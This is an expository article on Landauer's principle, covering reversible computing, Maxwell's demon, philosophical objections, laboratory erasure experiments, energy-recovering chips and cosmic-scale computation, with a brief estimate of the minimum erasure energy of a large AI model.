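# Landauer's principle and thermodynamic limits on AI computation

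## From Landauer's 1961 paper to reversible computing, 1961–1982

Under Landauer's principle, a computer that erases one random bit must release, on average, at least kT ln 2 of heat into its surroundings, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature of the surroundings, and ln 2 is about 0.693. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived it in 1961. People have since used it to estimate how much computation the universe could support, and how far the efficiency of brains and AI chips falls short of what physics allows.

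The limit behind such estimates applies to discarding information, which Landauer thought every useful computer would have to do. In 1973 Charles Bennett, his colleague at IBM, found a way to compute without discarding information. In 1982 Bennett applied the same ideas to Maxwell's demon, a puzzle about heat that physicists had been arguing over since 1867.

### Bits, heat and entropy

A bit is a choice between two values, which Landauer wrote as ZERO and ONE. To store a bit, a machine needs a physical object with two distinguishable states, such as a tiny magnet that can point up or down. Heat is energy in the disordered jiggling of atoms, and each independent way an object can move has very roughly kT of this energy.

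Entropy measures how many microscopic states a system may be in. If there are W equally likely states, the entropy is k ln W, so doubling the number of states adds k ln 2. If the states have unequal probabilities p, the entropy is the sum of −k p ln p over all of them. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of a closed system cannot fall on average. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T.

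### A particle in two wells

Landauer's *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* models a bit as a particle in a landscape with two valleys separated by a hill. The left valley represents ZERO and the right valley represents ONE. An operation called RESTORE TO ONE must leave the particle in the right valley, wherever it started.

If you know where the particle is, moving it to ONE takes no net energy. When it is already at ONE, you leave it alone. When it is at ZERO, you push it up the hill and then hold it back on the way down, recovering the energy you used. But these are two different routines, and a computer's circuits apply the same push whatever the data are.

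Landauer showed that, without friction, no single time-varying force can bring a particle to rest in ONE whether it starts in ZERO or ONE. Without friction, the laws of motion work equally well backwards in time. In reverse, a particle at rest in ONE would have to travel to ZERO on some occasions and stay at ONE on others under the same forces, which deterministic mechanics rules out. With friction, the task is easy. A strong force pushes the particle to the right, friction damps the bouncing, and the force is slowly removed.

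That establishes the need for friction but not the size of the loss, which Landauer calculated by counting states. In a large collection of bits, each equally likely to be ZERO or ONE, every microscopic arrangement that counts as a ZERO has a matching one that counts as a ONE. Each bit therefore has twice as many possible states as a bit that is certainly ONE. Resetting it to ONE halves that number and lowers its entropy by k ln 2. A computer running on its own batteries is a closed system, whose total entropy cannot drop, so entropy must rise elsewhere by at least k ln 2 per bit. If that increase appears as heat at temperature T, the heat is at least kT ln 2 per bit.

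At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, kT is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 = 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Multiplying by 0.693 gives 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.0179 electronvolts (one electronvolt is the energy that an electron gains in crossing one volt). Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, round these to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules and 0.018 electronvolts. Landauer was careful to present the figure as a minimum. The counting argument does not guarantee that any device can reach it, and real components in 1961 gave off vastly more heat.

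### Three bits and an AND

RESTORE TO ONE is the simplest example of what Landauer called a logically irreversible operation, one whose outputs do not uniquely determine its inputs. AND is also logically irreversible, because an output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10.

To show how the counting extends to such cases, Landauer considered a toy computer with three bits, p, q and r. Each cycle replaces both p and q with the old value of r, and replaces r with the old value of p AND q. The eight possible starting states lead to only four possible results.

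| Result (p, q, r) | Starting states that lead to it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000, 010, 100 | 3/8 |
| 110 | 001, 011, 101 | 3/8 |
| 001 | 110 | 1/8 |
| 111 | 111 | 1/8 |

If all eight starting states are equally likely, the entropy before the cycle is k ln 8, or 2.08k. After the cycle, the states are no longer equally likely, and the entropy is 1.26k. The difference is 0.82k, so the cycle must release at least 0.82kT of heat.

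Landauer's paper gives 1.18 kT here, which is a slip of units. The cycle destroys about 1.19 bits of information, and each bit corresponds to only 0.693 kT. Cattaneo, Leporati and Leporini, in *Fredkin Gates for Finite-valued Reversible and Conservative Logics*, work through the same table and get 0.82 kT. They get the same figure for a single AND gate with random inputs, because in both cases there is a three-in-four chance of a result shared by three different inputs, so the entropy loss is (3/4) k ln 3.

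### Bits whose values are no surprise

These calculations assume random data, but Landauer pointed out that computers seldom work on random data. If every bit to be reset is already ONE, the right procedure is to do nothing, which produces no heat. If every bit is ZERO, a procedure designed for that case can in principle change them all to ONE without raising the entropy of anything. A bit that is ONE nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.33k, and two bits that always agree have the entropy of a single bit. The minimum heat falls with the entropy, but only if the operator knows the pattern and designs the procedure for it.

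Bennett's *The Thermodynamics of Computation* (1982) examined what happens when a general-purpose erasure is applied to a bit whose value could have been known, using a small magnet as the memory. The first step removes the barrier between the magnet's two states. This changes nothing for a random bit, which might have been in either state anyway. A known bit, however, spreads from its original state over both, like gas expanding into an empty bottle, and its entropy needlessly rises by k ln 2. The erasure must then compress it back into one state, which takes kT ln 2 of work.

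Erasing a known bit releases the same heat as erasing a random one, but only the known bit's erasure permanently raises total entropy. Erasing a random bit moves entropy from the memory to the surroundings without changing the total, so the process could be reversed if done gently enough. Frank (2019), in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle*, treats this distinction as central. Frank argues that ejecting an isolated random bit into the environment need not raise total entropy. The permanent increase comes from ejecting bits that are correlated with others still in the machine, because the environment's thermal motion scrambles the correlation beyond recovery.

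Nearly everything that a computer erases is of this second kind. An intermediate result follows from the input, so anyone who still has the input can recompute it. Erasing it in the ordinary way wastes energy that a procedure exploiting this correlation could save. Landauer came close to such a procedure but then argued against it.

### Why Landauer thought a reversible computer would be useless

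Landauer knew that an irreversible operation can be part of a larger reversible one. The 1961 paper describes a three-bit device that leaves p and q unchanged and flips r only if p and q are both 1. If r starts at 0, it ends up as p AND q. Since the device preserves p and q, anyone can reconstruct the starting state. Engineers now call this device a Toffoli gate, according to *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023).

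A long program built this way fills the machine with intermediate results, because every AND needs a fresh 0 to write on and leaves behind bits that the program no longer needs. A program that runs indefinitely would need unlimited room for them. A program that stops can be given enough blank space in advance, but someone must first set about as many bits to ZERO as the program has steps, and setting bits to ZERO is the irreversible operation that the design was supposed to avoid. Landauer concluded that the reversible machine merely moved the irreversible step from running the program to loading it.

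The flaw is in the assumption that the clutter has to stay until somebody erases it.

### Compute, copy, run backwards

Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, gave a procedure that returns the scratch space to blank without erasing it. The machine first runs the computation while recording every step, so that each state determines the one before it. It then copies the answer onto a blank area. Finally, it runs the computation backwards, which undoes the record step by step and restores the original input, but leaves the copy of the answer unchanged.

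As a small example, we want to check whether three bits a, b and c are all 1, using the flipping device from Landauer's paper, two scratch bits w and x, and a blank bit for the answer. The run looks like this when a = b = c = 1.

| Stage | Action | w | x | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute | Flip w if a and b are both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute | Flip x if w and c are both 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
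| Copy | Flip the answer if x is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retrace | Flip x if w and c are both 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Retrace | Flip w if a and b are both 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two scratch bits end at 0 and can be reused. The same five actions restore them for all eight possible inputs, so nobody has to look at the data. Flipping a bit twice under the same condition restores it, and the conditions are the same the second time because a, b and c have not changed. This is the tailored procedure needed for correlated bits, which Landauer had remarked on.

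Copying is reversible for a similar reason. In *Notes on Landauer's principle, reversible computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, Bennett (2003) describes it as adding x to a register y that starts at zero. Subtracting x restores the zero, so a machine can also remove one of two identical copies reversibly.

The computer has to keep the input, because in general nobody can recover it from the answer. Erasing the input and the answer later releases heat, but the amount depends on their length, not on how many steps the computation took. Tommaso Toffoli, a computer scientist at MIT, called this the central result of a 1980 paper, in a passage that Cattaneo and colleagues quote.

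Frank notes that Yves Lecerf had anticipated Bennett's methods. A footnote in Bennett's paper credits Robert Keyes of IBM with remarking in 1970 that a saved history could be used to reverse a computation, though Keyes thought this impractical for a general-purpose machine. Landauer took Bennett's correction well. IBM's *Rolf W. Landauer* quotes Bennett as recalling, "He was very interested." In Physics Today (1991), Landauer credited Bennett with the first correct and complete description of reversible computation as a physical process.

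### What it costs in time and memory

Bennett proved the result for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in which a head reads and writes symbols on a tape. If the ordinary machine takes n steps and prints an answer of length l, the reversible one takes 4n + 4l + 5 steps. The factor is four because Bennett splits each step into a write and a move; counted in comparable steps, the work roughly doubles. The extra time is modest, but the extra memory can be large, because the record of the computation takes n + 1 squares of tape. A job of a million steps that ordinarily fits in 100 squares would need about a million more.

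Working in segments reduces the temporary storage. The machine runs part of the job, saves a snapshot, runs that part backwards to clear the record, and continues from the snapshot. It copies the final answer, then reverses the entire sequence to clear the snapshots. With the best choice of segment length, a job of n steps and s squares needs 2√(ns) squares of temporary storage. In the example above, that is 20,000 squares instead of a million. The machine performs each original step twice forwards and twice backwards.

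In 1989 Bennett extended the idea by dividing segments into smaller segments. According to *Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes* (2017), a computation with running time T and memory S then has a reversible version whose time grows as T^(1+ε), where ε is a small positive number, and whose memory grows as S log T. Theorists study such schemes as a game in which pebbles represent the snapshots and the player may place or remove one along a path only under certain conditions. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi proved in 1996 that no strategy in this game needs less memory than Bennett's.

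*Reversible Simulation of Irreversible Computation by Pebble Games* also describes a method outside the pebble game that needs only a fixed multiple of the original memory but can take exponentially longer, which makes it useless for large computations. *Time and Space Bounds for Reversible Simulation* describes a range of compromises between the two extremes, and leaves open whether any general method can keep both time and memory close to the original. These methods convert arbitrary programs, but Bennett observed in 1982 that many practical calculations, such as solving differential equations numerically, have reversible versions with no overhead.

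### Trading speed for heat

A logically reversible program need not release the heat set by the Landauer limit, but friction in the hardware still produces heat. Landauer's paper contained a model of how this heat depends on speed. Tilting the landscape so that ONE lies lower than ZERO by an energy 2A makes the particle eventually hop over the hill and release 2A as heat. A steeper tilt makes it hop sooner. An untilted bit keeps its value for cosh(A/kT) times as long as a tilted bit takes to switch. At A = 10 kT, each switch releases 20 kT, and the bit can switch about 11,000 times in the period for which it would keep its value untilted. In a second model, without a hill, the switching time is inversely proportional to A, so halving the time doubles the heat.

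A reversible machine can make its energy loss per step as small as desired by running slowly enough. Friction works the same way when a spoon is dragged through honey. At half the speed, the drag is half as strong, so moving the spoon the same distance loses half as much work to friction.

Bennett's chemical model for this was the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA in a cell. Random thermal jolts move the enzyme back and forth along the strand, and a supply of fresh ingredients biases it forwards. Bennett calculates that if the ingredients are 10 per cent more concentrated than at equilibrium, the enzyme takes eleven steps forward for every ten back, and each net step dissipates kT ln(11/10), about 0.1 kT, or roughly a seventh of the Landauer limit. The enzymes in living bacteria work faster, adding about 30 units a second, and dissipate about 20 kT for each.

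A computer of this design, driven by an energy e per step that is less than kT, runs at e/kT times its maximum speed. A machine that uses 0.01 kT per step therefore runs at 1% of its maximum speed. With no driving energy, it moves at random through the computation and needs about n² steps to finish one that is n steps long.

An irreversible program cannot use this method, and the reason amounts to a second derivation of Landauer's result. A machine that moves by random jolts will often step backwards. If each state has exactly one possible predecessor, a backward step undoes the last piece of work, and the machine soon repeats it. But if each state has two possible predecessors, the machine can back into states that were never part of the computation. Those states have multiple predecessors too, so the wrong states multiply until they outnumber the correct ones by hundreds of orders of magnitude.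 To keep the machine on course, the energy driving it forward must exceed about kT ln m per step, where m is the average number of predecessors. This minimum is kT ln 2 when m = 2 and zero for a reversible program, where m = 1.

Going slowly has limits, because wrong chemical reactions keep happening at their own rate however gently one drives the right ones. In Bennett's example, a copier with a built-in error rate of one in 10,000 makes about one error in 1,000 when driven at 0.1 kT per step and produces almost total garbage at 0.0001 kT. Better hardware lowers the built-in error rate, and Bennett found no thermodynamic lower limit on it.

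Fredkin and Toffoli's *Conservative Logic* (1982) explored a model of computing based on reversible physical laws. In theory, their best-known design computes at full speed with no loss of energy. Hard balls bounce off each other and off fixed mirrors, and the presence or absence of a ball represents 1 or 0. But each collision roughly doubles any error in a ball's path. Bennett estimated that an initial error of one part in 10¹⁵ would ruin the computation after a few dozen collisions, and that even with perfect balls, the shifting gravity of turbulent gas around nearby stars would ruin it within a few hundred. Correcting the paths would dissipate energy, which the design was meant to avoid.

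### Maxwell's demon

James Clerk Maxwell described the demon in an 1867 letter to the physicist Peter Guthrie Tait. The demon is a tiny being that guards a door between two chambers of gas. By letting fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, it makes one chamber hot and the other cold without doing any work, which lowers the entropy of the gas. The second law forbids this unless entropy rises somewhere else.

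In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a single molecule in a box whose walls are at temperature T. The demon slides a partition into the middle and finds out which half the molecule is in. It puts a piston on the empty side, and the molecule pushes the piston back until the molecule has the whole box again. One molecule in a volume V exerts a pressure of kT/V, so the work it does as V doubles is kT ln 2. The energy comes from the heat of the walls. The demon therefore seems to turn heat from a single source entirely into work, and it can start again at once.

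Most physicists who studied the problem attributed the missing entropy increase to measurement. Léon Brillouin argued that the demon must shine light on the molecule to see it, and that the light must be energetic enough to stand out from the thermal glow of the box. John von Neumann went further in a 1949 lecture, attributing a dissipation of kT ln 2 to every "elementary act of information", including each two-way decision and each unit of information sent. Szilard's own position is unclear. De Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves (2025), in *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon*, say that Szilard recognized that entropy must increase but didn't specify which step caused it. Bennett reads most of the 1929 paper as attributing the increase to measurement, but finds that its detailed mathematics places it at the resetting step.

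Landauer complained in 1961 that the arguments about measurement never properly defined it. Bennett's 1982 paper replaced them with an explicit account in which the demon is a mechanism whose memory has three states: S (standard, no information about the molecule's position), L (molecule on the left) and R (molecule on the right).

1. The memory is in S, and the partition goes in.
2. The demon measures, and its memory moves from S to L or R to match the molecule. This is copying onto a blank, so it is logically reversible. Bennett sketched a device to do it: a small magnet, held by an outside field at the point where it has no preferred direction, tips one way or the other under the faint influence of the molecule as the field slowly fades. Done slowly enough, this costs as little as one likes.
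3. The molecule expands against the piston and delivers kT ln 2 of work. The surroundings have lost k ln 2 of entropy.
4. The molecule again fills the box, and nothing about it reveals where it started. The memory is still in L or R, with equal probability, so it now holds k ln 2 of entropy.
5. To begin again, the demon must return its memory to S from either state. That is erasure of a random bit. It releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, which uses up all the work from step 3.

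The demon could put off erasing its memory if it had a long blank memory to fill, which would then serve as fuel. Bennett reckoned that a tape of N zeros can yield NkT ln 2 of work as it becomes random, much as compressed gas yields work as it expands. A tape with the first N binary digits of π would serve as well, because a reversible computer could first convert the random-looking digits into zeros while dissipating almost no energy. This would not work for a tape of coin tosses, since no short program regenerates it.

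Chattopadhyay and colleagues present Bennett's account as the resolution of the puzzle, as physicists usually do. The philosopher John Norton rejects it. He argues in *Inference* that a memory about to be erased is in only one of its possible states, so erasure only has to move it, and the logic does not require a compression.

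## Objections, laboratory tests and new devices, 1998–2026

Norton's objection is part of a longer dispute that he and John Earman, also a philosopher of physics, began in a two-part paper published in 1998 and 1999. Both accepted that Maxwell's demon must fail, but they doubted that Landauer's principle explains why.

Earman and Norton posed a dilemma. If the demon is a physical mechanism that obeys the second law, we know without examining its memory that entropy must rise somewhere in its cycle. Assigning kT ln 2 of heat to erasure then only infers from the law where that rise must occur. If we don't assume that the demon obeys the law, the claim that erasure releases this heat needs independent proof, and they could find none. Norton (2025) adds in *Too Good to be True* that some demons fail even though they have nothing one would naturally call a memory, such as a trapdoor that molecules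 knock open or a ratchet that collects random jolts.

Bennett replied in 2003 that the dilemma had "some justice". He defended the principle mainly as a teaching aid for correcting the older belief, shared by von Neumann and Brillouin, that every act of information processing dissipates about kT of energy. Norton answers that von Neumann was roughly right, but for reasons unrelated to information.

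### Attempts at a proof

Earman and Norton also described a demon that seemed to escape the principle. Its memory starts at L. If the molecule is on the left, the memory stays at L and the demon runs a routine that extracts work from that side. If the molecule is on the right, the memory changes to R and the demon runs a different routine, which ends by changing R back to L. Each routine starts with the memory at a known value, so neither seems to erase anything.

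Bennett traced the missing heat dissipation to the program's flow. Both routines end by jumping to the same first instruction. A demon at that instruction could have come from either routine, so the jump is logically irreversible and dissipates enough heat to offset the work the demon extracts.

In 2007 James Ladyman and three co-authors offered a general proof, which Ladyman and Robertson defended in *Landauer Defended* (2013). The proof supposes that some machine can reset an unknown bit for less than the Landauer limit. If this machine served as the memory in Szilard's one-molecule engine, each cycle would deliver more work than the reset used. Repeating the cycle would reliably turn heat into work with no other effect. The second law forbids this, so no such machine exists.

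This proof assumes the second law and so accepts the first half of the dilemma, as Ladyman and Robertson (2014) acknowledge in *Going Round in Circles*. Norton objected that the operations used in the proof would also allow erasure without dissipating heat. His procedure removes the partition from a one-molecule memory, puts it back and checks which side the molecule is on, repeating these steps until the molecule is on the ZERO side. Ladyman and Robertson answered that something has to record the molecule's position to decide whether to stop, and that resetting this record dissipates heat.

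Frank starts from the laws of motion instead. Distinct physical states evolve into distinct physical states, so the entropy of a closed system stays constant if one tracks every detail. Part of that entropy is in the computer's logical state, and the rest is in everything else. An operation that merges logical states lowers the first part, so the rest must rise by at least as much. The loss of correlations then makes the increase permanent. Frank considers this argument rigorous, and it is, given its premises. But Norton counts any argument from standard physics equivalent to the second law as accepting the first half of the dilemma, so he could accept the mathematics and still deny that it reveals a new principle.

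Norton would also reject the premise that uncertainty about a stored bit counts as thermodynamic entropy. In ordinary thermal physics, probabilities describe a system that moves among its states, but a stored bit stays in one state, so the probabilities describe only our ignorance of it. On Norton's account, the k ln 2 of entropy arises when the eraser removes the barrier and lets the particle spread over both wells. If so, erasing a symmetrical memory creates k ln 2 of entropy whatever the probability of finding a ONE, and Norton says that nobody has offered a procedure that creates less.

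Such a procedure is easy to describe if one ignores fluctuations. If a bit is ONE nine times in ten, the operator starts by slowly raising the ZERO well by kT ln 9 with the barrier still up. The particle is in that well one time in ten, so this takes 0.22 kT of work on average. Thermal motion would now also put the particle in ONE nine times in ten, so removing the barrier doesn't change the odds. Pushing the particle fully into ONE takes another 0.11 kT. The total is 0.33 kT, which matches the entropy formula. Norton could reply that the formula works here only because the operator has matched the thermal odds to the stored ones, the one case in which he accepts it, but an operator who knows the odds can always match them.

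### Does every step cost more than the limit?

Norton's later argument would matter more to engineers. A process that wastes no energy has to stay in balance at every stage, with only the slightest push forwards. *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation* (Norton, 2013) argues that the random motion of molecules overwhelms so slight a push.

The argument uses free energy, F, which is a system's energy minus its temperature times its entropy. The probability of finding a fluctuating system at a given stage is proportional to exp(−F/kT). In a perfectly balanced process F is the same throughout, so the system is as likely to be at the beginning as at the end. To favour the end, the process must create entropy:

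ΔS = k ln(P₂/P₁)

Here P₂ is the probability that the process has finished, and P₁ is the probability that it is back at the start. Creating k ln 2 of entropy makes finishing only twice as likely as being back at the start. A free-energy drop of 3 kT gives odds of 20 to 1, and 25 kT gives odds of 72 billion to 1. Cooling the machine reduces the energy required but not the entropy.

Norton gives the example of a one-molecule gas holding up a piston. The piston must be extremely light because one molecule exerts so little pressure, and thermal motion makes such a light piston bounce about. Its typical fluctuation in height equals its average height. These fluctuations would overwhelm the slow, controlled compression described in textbooks.

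If Norton is right, the minimum energy a computation must dissipate depends on how many separate steps it has and how reliable they must be, not on whether its logic is reversible. The Landauer limit would still be a valid but rather weak lower bound on the energy dissipated by erasure. The objection would be a bigger problem for reversible computing, whose appeal is that the energy dissipated per step can approach zero. Frank says no known lower bound on that energy applies to every technology.

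Ladyman and Robertson dispute the model, arguing that a computer drives its steps instead of waiting for fluctuations to produce them. A gas passes through the same states when it expands as when it is compressed, so the states' free energies alone cannot determine which way it goes. They add that Norton's reasoning does not depend on the system being small, so it would rule out perfectly reversible processes at every scale. Norton accepts that consequence, since a loss of 25 kT is negligible in a steam engine. In response to an earlier version of their argument, Norton (2013) said he could not see how their remarks on fluctuations reversed his result. Ladyman and Robertson do not dismiss the concern about treating single molecules as if they could undergo reversible processes.

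In *Some Like It Hot* (2019), the physicists Jordan and Manikandan similarly replied that an outside source of work, such as a slowly changing electric field, can push the particle where it needs to go. Norton responded that the field and the circuits producing it also fluctuate, and that suppressing those fluctuations creates entropy too.

The energy dissipated per bit depends heavily on how the machine is controlled, because Norton's formula applies to each step and a step can involve many bits. If one controller moves a million bits together and dissipates 25 kT to do so reliably, the dissipation per bit is 0.000025 kT. Frank describes circuits that would change the state of a whole network of logic gates in a single slow step. Bennett's enzyme-like computer goes further and lets the entire computation wander back and forth until it falls into an energy trap at the end. Norton calls this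 wandering irreversible, like a gas expanding into empty space, but spreading over a million equally likely positions creates only k ln 1,000,000 of entropy, about 14k for the whole run. Norton's argument is a serious objection to machines that must complete each tiny step separately, but it does not show that every reversible computer must dissipate several kT per logical operation.

Positions in this debate have converged somewhat. *Shakin' All Over* (Myrvold 2020) proves Landauer's principle within statistical mechanics without neglecting fluctuations. In a joint 2023 note, Myrvold and Norton explain that this proof does not commit Myrvold to Norton's stronger result. Erasure can require dissipation separate from that needed to control fluctuations. It is still disputed whether the dissipation from controlling fluctuations can be made negligible, and whether a stored bit has entropy at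 all.

### A glass bead in two wells of light

Landauer's particle in two valleys was a thought experiment until a group in Lyon built one. The first results appeared in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives a fuller account.

The particle was a silica bead 2 micrometres across, suspended in water. A laser beam pulled the bead toward the beam's focus. The group switched the beam between two points about a micrometre apart, 10,000 times a second, which created two wells with a barrier between them. The left well represented 0 and the right well represented 1.

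1. With the laser at 48 milliwatts, the barrier was more than 8 kT high. The bead would have hopped over it only about once in 3,000 seconds, so the memory was stable.
2. The group dimmed the laser to 15 milliwatts over one second. The barrier fell to about 2.2 kT, and the typical hopping time fell to about 10 seconds.
3. They moved the whole water cell, slowly at first and then faster, so that the water dragged the bead towards the left well.
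4. They stopped the cell and raised the barrier again over one second.

Half the runs began with the bead on the left and half with it on the right. The experimenters knew where the bead started in each run but did not use that knowledge, because they followed the same procedure for both. They repeated each setting a few hundred times.

The heat was too small for a thermometer to detect in the surrounding water, so the group computed it from the bead's path, which a camera recorded 502 times a second to within 5 nanometres. At each moment, the heat released is the force on the bead times the distance it moves. On average, only the drag from the water should contribute, since raising the barrier returns the energy that lowering it took. The group estimated the other contributions by simulation rather than measuring them. The preprint gives these as 0.7 kT, "only 10%" of the limit. Ten per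 cent would be 0.07 kT, so the printed 0.7 is probably an error.

Slower erasures released less heat. If τ is the time in seconds for which the drag was applied, a good fit to the average is

Q = kT (ln 2 + 8.15/τ)

which gives 2.3 kT for a 5-second pull and 1.1 kT for a 20-second one. When the group let the data choose the first term as well, it came out at 0.72 kT, against a predicted 0.69 kT. Individual averages were uncertain by about 0.15 kT. In some runs the bead released less heat than the limit, or even absorbed heat, because a lucky jolt carried it the right way. The limit applies only to the average.

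### Erasure that sometimes fails

A bead that ends up in the wrong well complicates the comparison. If erasure succeeds with probability p, some uncertainty about the bit remains, and the minimum average heat is lower:

Q ≥ kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

At p = 0.95, the bracketed term is 0.693 − 0.049 − 0.150, or about 0.49. Tolerating one failure in twenty therefore lowers the minimum by nearly 30%. At p = 0.5, the procedure erases nothing and the minimum is zero.

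In the settings used for the fit, the force put the bead in the correct well in 95 to 99% of runs. Bérut and colleagues averaged the heat over only the successful runs to approximate a procedure that always works. This is reasonable only when failures are rare. In one 40-second setting, 80% of runs succeeded, and these released 0.59 kT on average, an apparent violation of the Landauer limit. The average over all runs was 0.26 kT, which is above the minimum of 0.19 kT for an 80% success rate.

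The group also checked the limit in a way that does not require slow erasure. They averaged exp(−W/kT), where W is the work done on the bead in one run. This average gives extra weight to the rare runs that needed little work. For successful runs, theory predicts exactly 1/(2p), which is close to one half when p is close to 1, and taking the logarithm gives about kT ln 2. The data agreed at every duration except the 5-second pull, perhaps because low-work runs were too rare there to sample well.

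According to *Going Round in Circles*, Norton objects that the experiment's procedure includes an unnecessary step that dissipates heat, and that the measurement leaves out the heat produced by the rest of the apparatus. The second objection is hard to deny. The experiment confirms the prediction for the bead and its water, but it cannot establish how much energy a complete eraser must use to control its own fluctuations.

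### Electric traps, magnets and single atoms

Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2016), in *Feedback traps for virtual potentials*, replaced the laser wells with electric forces. A camera located a 1.5-micrometre bead every 5 milliseconds, and a computer applied the force the bead would have felt in a two-well landscape. The landscape existed only in software, so they could shape it freely. Extrapolated to infinitely slow erasure, the average work was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT. The average heat from the same runs was 0.69 ± 0.16 kT. Heat is harder to measure precisely because the bead constantly exchanges about kT with the water, even when undisturbed. These figures, too, exclude the energy used by the computer, camera and lighting.

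A magnet is closer to a real memory. In *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014), Hong, Lambson and colleagues made arrays of nickel-iron magnets less than 100 nanometres across. They applied one magnetic field to remove the barrier between "up" and "down" and another to push every magnet into the same state. They reflected laser light from about 10,000 magnets at a time to measure how the magnetization lagged behind the fields, and used this lag to calculate the energy lost.

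Five trials at room temperature averaged 1.45 ± 0.35 kT per bit, and a second series at 300 to 400 kelvin gave 1.0 ± 0.22 kT. Hong and colleagues describe their result as within two standard deviations of the limit, which is true of the second series, but the first is about 2.2 standard deviations above the limit. They attribute most of the excess to magnets slightly misaligned with the fields. The experiment shows that a practical kind of bit can come within a factor of about two of the limit, though each sweep of the fields took 20 minutes and the figures exclude the energy used by the electromagnets.

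Frank lists two further tests. In 2018, Yan and colleagues confirmed the principle in a quantum experiment at the scale of a single atom. In 2012, Orlov and colleagues tested whether an operation that erases no information can lose less than kT ln 2 of energy. They moved charge through a resistor and measured a loss much smaller than that. This result supports reversible computing more directly than any erasure experiment can.

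### The cost of speed and of useless memories

These experiments rely on stochastic thermodynamics, the theory of heat, work and entropy for small, fluctuating systems. It defines the work and heat for each individual run, even when the system is driven too fast to stay in equilibrium. Landauer's counting argument gives the minimum heat released by an erasure with unlimited time, and stochastic thermodynamics gives the extra heat released when the erasure must finish within a set time.

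For slow erasure, the extra heat is inversely proportional to the time allowed, as in the fit to the Lyon data. How long counts as slow depends on the memory. In Gavrilov and Bechhoefer's trap, the natural unit of time was the roughly 9 seconds the bead needs to diffuse between the wells. A memory that uses a smaller particle with less far to go can be erased much faster for the same extra heat.

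The theory also applies to memories that track a changing world. Susanne Still and colleagues showed in 2012 that storing information useless for prediction wastes energy. Each time the outside signal changes, the average wasted work is

kT × (information about the present signal − information about the next signal)

with information measured so that one bit equals ln 2. Suppose a memory accurately records a signal that is always 0 or 1. If the next value is a fresh coin toss, the record says nothing about it, and the memory wastes kT ln 2. If the signal keeps its value nine times in ten, the record is a useful guide, and the waste falls to 0.33 kT. If the signal never changes, there is no waste. The memory can lose more energy afterwards as it adjusts to the new signal.

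A learning system of the kind the equation describes therefore dissipates extra energy when it stores accidental details of its data, and its predictions also get worse. For a large AI model with a trillion 16-bit parameters, erasing all of them once at the Landauer limit and at room temperature would take only about 46 billionths of a joule. Bounds of this kind explain why learning must use some energy, but that minimum is a tiny fraction of the electricity AI companies use.

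### Chips that recover their energy

An ordinary chip represents a 1 by charging a wire to a voltage V. Applying the full voltage at once to a wire of capacitance C wastes ½CV² as heat, and discharging the wire wastes the same amount again. A reversible chip raises the voltage gradually. When the ramp lasts much longer than the circuit's response time, the loss is about CV² times the response time divided by the ramp time. A ramp 100 times longer than the response time therefore cuts the charging loss fiftyfold. The chip then lowers the voltage just as gradually and returns the charge to the power supply for reuse.

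This is the principle behind Orlov's test, and Vaire Computing, a start-up that MIT Technology Review covered in September 2026, is trying to use it in commercial chips. The logic also has to be reversible, because a wire holding an unwanted result can be discharged gradually only if that result can be determined from the rest of the circuit. The power supply is another difficulty, because it has to produce the ramps and recover the charge with little loss. A fair measure of energy recovery must therefore include the supply as well as the logic.

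Another approach is to make the memory from superconductors, which carry current without resistance but work only when very cold. In October 2026, researchers reported a superconducting memory bit with an estimated energy use of about five times the Landauer limit. The limit is proportional to temperature, so at 4 kelvin, for example, it is 75 times lower than at 300 kelvin. But even a perfect refrigerator releases 75 joules into a 300-kelvin room for each joule it removes at 4 kelvin, which cancels this reduction. If the estimate refers to the limit at the bit's own temperature, the total energy use, including refrigeration, is at least five times the room-temperature limit, or 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, and real refrigerators need several times more energy than perfect ones.

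## Estimates of computation on a cosmic scale, 1979–2019

Refrigerating a computer saves no energy overall because refrigeration takes work, but the Landauer limit also falls when the surroundings cool on their own. The universe has been cooling since the Big Bang because its expansion stretches the radiation left over from that time, which is now at about 2.7 kelvin. With one joule, a computer can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits in surroundings at room temperature, and about 110 times as many at 2.7 kelvin.

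### Thinking more slowly in a colder universe

In 1978 the physicist Freeman Dyson lectured on whether life could use the cooling of the expanding universe to go on forever. In *Time Without End* (Dyson, 1979), he assumed that a mind depends on the arrangement of its parts and not on their material, so it could move from flesh into a computer or a cloud of charged dust. He also proposed a scaling rule, under which a copy of a living creature with every energy in it reduced tenfold, in surroundings ten times colder, would have the same experiences ten times more slowly.

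Under this rule, a thought produces the same amount of entropy at any temperature. Dyson estimated that a human, who gives off about 200 watts at 300 kelvin, produces 10²³ bits of entropy in each second-long moment of consciousness. The heat released is the entropy times the temperature, so a creature at a tenth of the temperature needs a tenth of the energy for each moment. It also has a tenth as many moments per second, so it uses a hundredth of the power.

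Getting rid of the heat is harder. The most power that a given quantity of matter can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature, while the creature's heat output falls only with the square. Below a certain temperature it would produce heat faster than it could radiate it. Dyson's solution was hibernation, in which the creature thinks in bursts and keeps radiating while it sleeps. In Dyson's example, the creature's temperature and the fraction of time it spends awake both fall as t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the universe. Then:

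- subjective time gained per year falls as t^(−3/4)
- energy used per year falls as t^(−9/8)

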